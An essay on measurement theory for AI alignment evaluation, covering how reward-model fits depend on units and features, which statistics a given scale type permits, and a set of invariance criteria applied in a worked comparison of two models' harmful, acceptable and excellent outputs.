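Developers usually add a penalty proportional to w₁² + w₂² to keep the weights from growing without limit. Without this penalty, the unit of length wouldn't matter. A unit k times smaller makes the recorded lengths k times larger, and dividing w₂ by k restores every reward. But that also divides the penalty on w₂ by k², so the penalised fit favours features recorded in small units.

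Suppose that, in every comparison, the winning response is one point more accurate and 100 words longer. The data can't show which difference mattered, so the penalty decides. Setting the derivative of the penalised fit to zero makes the weights proportional to the feature differences. Now let the reward model compare response P, which is one point more accurate, with response Q, which is 50 words longer. In this table, c and d are positive constants:

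| Unit of length | Winner's lead in accuracy and length | Fitted weights | r(P) − r(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1 and 1 | c and c | c − 0.5c = 0.5c |
| 10 words | 1 and 10 | d and 10d | d − 50d = −49d |

The model ranks P above Q if the developer counts length in hundreds of words, and Q above P if the developer counts it in tens. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the unit, but the weights then depend on how much each feature varies in the dataset. This scaling also doesn't help with duplicated features. If length enters the model twice, two weights of w/2 have the same effect as one weight of w, with half the penalty.

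A fixed limit on the size of the weights causes similar trouble. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the limit to a budget, most of which goes to comparisons between responses that are far apart. Their example has a single voter. With specific numbers, let the voter value responses at 0.5 × detail + 1 × safety, and let three responses have these features:

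| Response | Detail | Safety | Value to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If the squares of the weights must sum to 1, the best fit to the voter's three choices puts nearly all the weight on detail and ranks b above c, contrary to what the voter wants. If we record safety in a unit 20 times smaller, so that c scores 2, the same procedure ranks all three correctly.

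Removing the explicit limit on the weights doesn't always help. Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters, and explain that disagreement between voters restrains the weights much as a limit does. If the data contain near-duplicate responses, the fitted reward can then rank one response above another even when every principle ranks them the other way round. Polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and small neural networks can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy show that linear rewards do follow the principles' unanimous rankings in an idealised dataset, where comparisons point equally often in every direction and the two responses in every pair are the same distance apart.

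### Richer features can expose disagreement

The choice of features can also determine whether people's preferences appear consistent. In an example adapted from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), response X is polite, Y is detailed and Z is both. Across all annotators, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two thirds of the time.

A reward model whose only feature is politeness must give X and Z the same reward. Y loses to one of them as often as it beats the other, so polite responses as a group tie with Y and the cycle disappears. But the model wrongly predicts a tie between X and Z. With both features, the model can give all three responses different rewards, but no rewards fit the choices, because under the Bradley–Terry model each two-thirds majority requires a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69. The three gaps would add up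 to 2.08, but reward gaps around a cycle always sum to zero.

Dong and colleagues measure how much worse a reward model predicts choices than the true choice rates would, and prove that this excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss is the information lost by treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost is the mismatch that remains between the reward and the choice rates after averaging over responses with identical features. In the example, the best reward predicts a tie for every pair whether the model has one feature or two, so the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison of different responses. This excess is all embedding loss when politeness is the only feature, and all agreement cost when the model has both features.

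Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and MT-Bench conversations. As they added dimensions to the representation, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which they give as a reason not to use the richest representation available.

The split is sound, but that advice needs a qualification. A richer representation that keeps every distinction made by the previous one can't raise the lowest loss a reward could achieve on the same comparisons, because the reward can ignore the extra features. Any rise in the total must come from restrictions on the reward or from imperfect fitting. The trade-off matters more when evaluators interpret disagreement. If one team reports that its annotators' preferences fit a single scale and another finds cycles, the two teams may have the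 same preference data but use different features to describe the outcomes.

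## Which invariances should an alignment evaluation be required to have?

Statisticians and psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether the type of a scale restricts what an analyst may do with the numbers. If it does, an evaluator isn't allowed to average ordinal grades. Even if averaging is allowed, the evaluator may still draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

### Does the type of scale restrict the statistics?

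Stevens listed the statistics permitted for each type of scale. Nominal scales allow only counts and the most common value. Ordinal scales add medians and percentiles, interval scales add means and standard deviations, and ratio scales add geometric means. Later authors extended the rule to significance tests, so a t-test, which compares means, requires an interval scale.

*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) reviews the long dispute that followed. Frederic Lord objected in 1953 with a story about football players' numbers. These numbers are nominal, since they only tell players apart, but a statistician in the story averages them because "the numbers don't remember where they come from". The average helps show whether somebody has tampered with the machine that issues the numbers. Scholten and Borsboom replied in 2009 that this conclusion is about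 the machine rather than the players, and that the machine's bias has an interval scale, so Lord's example obeys Stevens's rule.

Hand traces the disagreement to different views of measurement. On the representational view, numbers represent relations among real things, as lengths represent how rods compare when laid side by side and combine when laid end to end. On the operational view, numbers are useful if they predict well, whether or not anyone understands the mechanism. An evaluator who uses grades to predict user complaints can therefore choose between the codes 0, 5, 10 and 0, 7, 10 by checking which predicts complaints better. The resulting verdict is about complaints, so an evaluator who wants to say which model does less harm needs codes that represent harm.

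*Measured Inference* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025) defends a position between accepting and rejecting Stevens's restrictions. Suppose a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. Men average 3.2, women average 2.1, and a t-test finds a significant difference. Mayo-Wilson accepts the conclusion that men and women gave different answers, which needs no theory of scales. But the executive wants to know about attitudes, or who is likely to leave, and the t-test alone doesn't establish either.

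A memory experiment that Geoffrey Loftus discussed in 1978 shows how the second step can fail. In Mayo-Wilson's version, one group's rate of correct recall falls by about 25 percentage points over time and another's by about 8. If recall is a curved function of memory strength, the first group's memory strength may have fallen by 0.2 and the second's by 0.3. In that case, the group that seems to forget faster is forgetting more slowly. An evaluator could make the same mistake by claiming that training reduced deception more in one model than in another, even if it clearly reduced deception in both.

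According to Mayo-Wilson, we can safely infer a claim about an attribute from the numbers that measure it if the claim is meaningful for the attribute and the numbers are on one of its permissible scales. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose we know only the order in which runners from two teams finished a race. Places are not a permissible scale for time, but if every runner on one team finished ahead of every runner on the other, the first team must have the faster average time. Mayo-Wilson notes that stochastic dominance between the teams' places is enough to support this kind of conclusion, as it is between two models' grades.

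### The same dispute about search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have tested how much the type of scale matters in practice. One of their metrics, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. Suppose system A puts the first relevant result in position 1 for one query and position 4 for another, while system B puts it in position 2 for both. A has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.625 versus 0.5), but B has the better mean position (2 versus 2.5).

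Ferrante and colleagues propose replacing such metrics with equally spaced versions. They list every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results of a given length, sort the patterns by the original metric, and number the metric's distinct values 1, 2, 3 and so on. For lists of four results, reciprocal rank can be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1, and these values become 1 to 5. A then scores 5 and 2, while B scores 4 both times, so B has the higher average, 4 to A's 3.5.

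Ferrante and colleagues tried this on three test collections with 50 queries each and between 72 and 129 search systems. With reciprocal rank, the correlation between the original and new rankings of systems was as low as 0.67, which means about one pair of systems in six changed order. The cleanest evidence comes from two versions of a metric called rank-biased precision, which put all possible result lists in the same order and differ only in how they space the scores. Their average scores over queries still ordered roughly 2% of pairs of systems differently.

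The results of significance tests changed more. On average, the number of system pairs that gained or lost a significant difference was about 25% of the number that originally had one. This average includes metrics that divide by the number of relevant documents for each query, and for these the transformation also changes how much each query counts. For metrics without this effect, and tests that assume an interval scale, about 13% lost significance and 5% gained it. Ferrante and colleagues interpret the changes as a tendency towards fewer errors. But nobody knows which systems truly differ, so the results show that spacing affects significance but can't establish whether equal spacing is more accurate.

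In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Moffat (2022) replies that unequal steps are fine if there is an external reason for each number. Academic ranks are ordinal, but a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week can calculate an average salary. Likewise, if users would pay 1 cent for a list whose first relevant result is at position 1 and half a cent if it is at position 2, reciprocal rank measures what the lists are worth to them. Equal steps would imply that moving the first relevant result from position 99 to 100 is as bad as moving it from 1 to 2, which Moffat finds implausible.

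In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) answer that equal spacing is part of the definition of an interval scale. The usual construction requires that, if one difference is larger than another, some object divides the larger difference so that one part equals the smaller. They add that a sensible reason for choosing a number doesn't make the resulting statements meaningful in the technical sense.

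Moffat's argument about spacing is stronger. The condition applies to the attribute, and amounts of money satisfy it even if a university pays only four different salaries. The lottery method can also give utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1, because lotteries supply the points in between. But Ferrante and colleagues are right that a plausible reason isn't enough. The reason has to determine the ratios of the gaps, as prices and lotteries do. A survey showing that people like excellent answers more than acceptable ones doesn't determine those ratios.

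Equal spacing removes the dependence on the original codes, but with graded outcomes it also lets an unused category change the verdict. Suppose model A's outputs are all acceptable, while 40% of model B's are harmful and 60% are excellent. If harmful, acceptable and excellent are numbered 1, 2 and 3, A's mean is 2 and B's is 2.2, so B wins. If the evaluator then adds the category "poor" between harmful and acceptable, the four categories are numbered 1 to 4. Neither model produces a poor output, but A's mean becomes 3 and B's becomes 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, so A wins.

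### What proposals for measuring AI ask for

Two recent proposals would bring measurement theory into AI evaluation. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) separates four levels: the broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the measurements. For example, to measure how far a model's outputs demean social groups, researchers might define the concept by linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Annotators would count these patterns in each output, and the researchers would add up the counts.

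Wallach and colleagues also list several kinds of validity to check, of which structural validity is the closest to an invariance test. Checking it means testing whether the rule for combining the counts matches how the patterns relate to the concept. They mention the four types of scale but give no procedure for finding out which conclusions survive a change of scale. Such a procedure would help with their own example. An output with two mild patterns has a higher total than one with a single severe pattern, but the order reverses if the severe pattern is more than twice as demeaning as a mild one. The total is a sound count of patterns, but it measures how demeaning a text is only if the patterns are equally bad.

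Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, gets closer to a test by asking researchers to declare four things with every measurement claim: the things they measured and the relations among them, the number system, the mapping from one to the other, and the transformations that preserve the empirical information. For a leaderboard, these might be a set of models ordered by "at least as capable as", the real numbers, a score that preserves the order, and all increasing functions. A reader would then know which transformations to try, but Perrier doesn't explain how to check whether a particular verdict holds under them.

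### Seven criteria

The following table uses these ideas to set requirements for an evaluation. It combines earlier work with new material, and the last column identifies the source of each part.

| Criterion | Test | Cost | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the admissible transformations | State what the raters observed and which recodings would fit it equally well | The evaluator may have to admit that the scale is only ordinal | Perrier |
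| Prove whether the verdict survives them | For means of ordinal grades, check for dominance; otherwise look for a proof or a counterexample | Many pairs of models remain unranked | Suppes and Zinnes's definition of meaningfulness, applied to verdicts |
| Report the mildest reversal | Find the smallest recoding that changes the verdict | Requires an agreed measure of mildness | Robertson's idea of robustness; Kaiser and Lepinteur's search |
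| Vary the thresholds | Recompute the verdict over a range of cut-offs chosen in advance | Requires more outputs, because extreme cut-offs count rare events | Synthesis |
| Swap labels and wordings | Compare the change with the change between identical repeats | At least four runs instead of one | Zhang and colleagues' baseline; its use as a requirement is synthesis |
| Add clones | Duplicate a model, prompt, response or category and recompute | Someone has to decide what counts as a duplicate | Procaccia and colleagues for rewards; the extension to evaluations is synthesis |
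| Justify any common unit | Give an external reason that fixes the ratios of the gaps | Requires lotteries, payments or data on consequences | Moffat; the condition on ratios is synthesis |

The third criterion goes back to Stephen Robertson, a search engine researcher quoted by Ferrante and colleagues. Robertson suggested that a conclusion is robust if it looks the same under any transformation, and sensitive if it is easy to find one that changes it. Readers can judge how easy it is if the evaluator reports the mildest recoding that reverses the conclusion. With three categories, the evaluator can report how far the middle category's code has to move to reverse it. With more categories, the evaluator needs a measure such as Kaiser and Lepinteur's index of curvature, and the mildest recoding could depend on which index is used.

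A verdict fails the fifth criterion if rewording that preserves the information changes the verdict clearly more often than repeating the same wording does.

Timing matters for the seventh. Moffat discusses conference organisers who convert referees' recommendations into numbers, and defends their choice provided they settle the conversion before seeing which papers it favours. An evaluator who picks the number for "acceptable" after seeing the results can often choose the winner.

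A verdict that fails a criterion may still be true, but the failure shows that it depends on an assumption, which the evaluator has to defend or state alongside the verdict.

### Auditing the comparison of models A and B

Suppose model A's outputs are always acceptable, while model B's are harmful 40% of the time and excellent 60% of the time. An evaluator scores harmful outputs as 0, acceptable ones as 5 and excellent ones as 10, and reports that B is better than A.

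The first step is to ask where the codes came from. If the raters only sorted outputs into three ordered categories, every increasing function of the codes is admissible.

The verdict then fails the second criterion because the two distributions cross. A comparison of B with its improved version, which is harmful only 20% of the time, would pass without anyone having to justify the codes.

The mildest reversal for A and B moves "acceptable" from 5 to just above 6, which corresponds to a curvature slightly above 0.2. This is at the edge of the range that Kaiser and Lepinteur consider plausible for ratings of wellbeing. Their figures come from people rating their own lives, so they are only a rough guide to how judges space three grades of output, but I see no reason in them to rule this reversal out.

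The break-even point also has a margin of error. If the evaluator sampled 100 outputs from B, a 95% confidence interval for its share of excellent outputs runs from about 50% to 70%. B's true mean, and therefore the code at which the two models tie, could be anywhere from 5 to 7. With 1,000 outputs, the range narrows to between 5.7 and 6.3. A larger sample makes the break-even point more precise but doesn't determine whether the code for "acceptable" should be above or below it.

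Changing the threshold reverses the result again. A wins if the evaluator counts outputs that are acceptable or better, and B wins if the evaluator counts only excellent outputs.

The next check requires the evaluator to run the judge again, both with the original instructions and with an equivalent rewording. Suppose that repeating the original instructions changes the share of B's outputs classified as harmful by at most 2 percentage points, while the rewording raises it from 40% to 50% because the judge now classifies some excellent outputs as harmful. B's mean falls to 5, and the models tie even under the original codes. The evaluator should find out why the rewording changed the judge's classifications before arguing about the codes.

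Cloning matters mainly for prompts. Suppose B's harmful outputs all come from 40 of 100 prompts, and the evaluator adds one copy of each of those 40. B is now harmful on 80 of 140 prompts, and its mean falls to 4.3, below A's 5. To decide whether the copies should count, the evaluator needs data on how often users send such prompts. Splitting "excellent" into two categories with the same code doesn't affect either mean.

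The last step is to replace the codes with values that someone can defend. Lotteries would show which model any one person should prefer.

Suppose three people affected by the decision disagree, putting acceptable at 5, 5 and 9. The average is 6.3, which favours A, but two of the three prefer B. Averaging also assumes that the difference between harmful and excellent matters equally to all three, which we can't infer from their answers about lotteries. Someone who would suffer the harm may have far more at stake than someone who would not.

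The evaluator can defend the claim that B has the higher expected value for anyone who puts acceptable less than 60% of the way from harmful to excellent, as measured by lotteries, but not the unconditional claim that B is better. The conditional claim holds under every change of zero and unit, though it still depends on the sample of prompts and on the judge's classifications.

### Why more invariance isn't always better

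Requiring invariance under every possible change would leave only metrics that can't measure alignment. A metric that stays the same under every permutation of the outcomes, including one that swaps harmful and excellent, must give an always-harmful model the same score as an always-excellent one. One such metric is the share of a model's most common outcome, which is 60% for B and would also be 60% for a model that was harmful 60% of the time and excellent 40% of the time. This share can measure consistency but can't distinguish harm from help. Relabelling tests should therefore change names that carry no information, such as "option 1" and "option 2", and keep the meaning of the outcomes fixed.

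An invariant measurement can still be invalid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of an intelligence test in a language that some of the children don't speak. Any increasing transformation of the scores would preserve the children's ranking, but that ranking would partly reflect who understood the questions. Similarly, a model that has seen a safety test during training may dominate other models on that test without being safer.

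Purely ordinal metrics also can't reflect how much worse an extremely bad outcome is than the others. Suppose one model always produces acceptable outcomes, while another produces excellent outcomes 99% of the time and the worst outcome on the scale 1% of the time. An ordinal metric compares them the same way whether that worst outcome is a nuisance or a catastrophe, because the order of the three outcomes is the same.

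Utilities can distinguish a nuisance from a catastrophe. If an excellent outcome is worth 1 and an acceptable one 0.7, the second model has the higher expected utility unless the worst outcome is worth −29 or less. Its expected utility is therefore higher than the first model's if the worst outcome is a nuisance worth 0, but lower if it is a catastrophe worth −99.

An evaluator who can't obtain such utilities could rank models by their rate of catastrophes first and use other outcomes only to break ties. No order-preserving recoding changes that ranking. But the rule ranks a useless model that causes 9 catastrophes in 10 million uses above an excellent one that causes 10, so an evaluator who uses it is still making an extreme judgment about how much a catastrophe matters.
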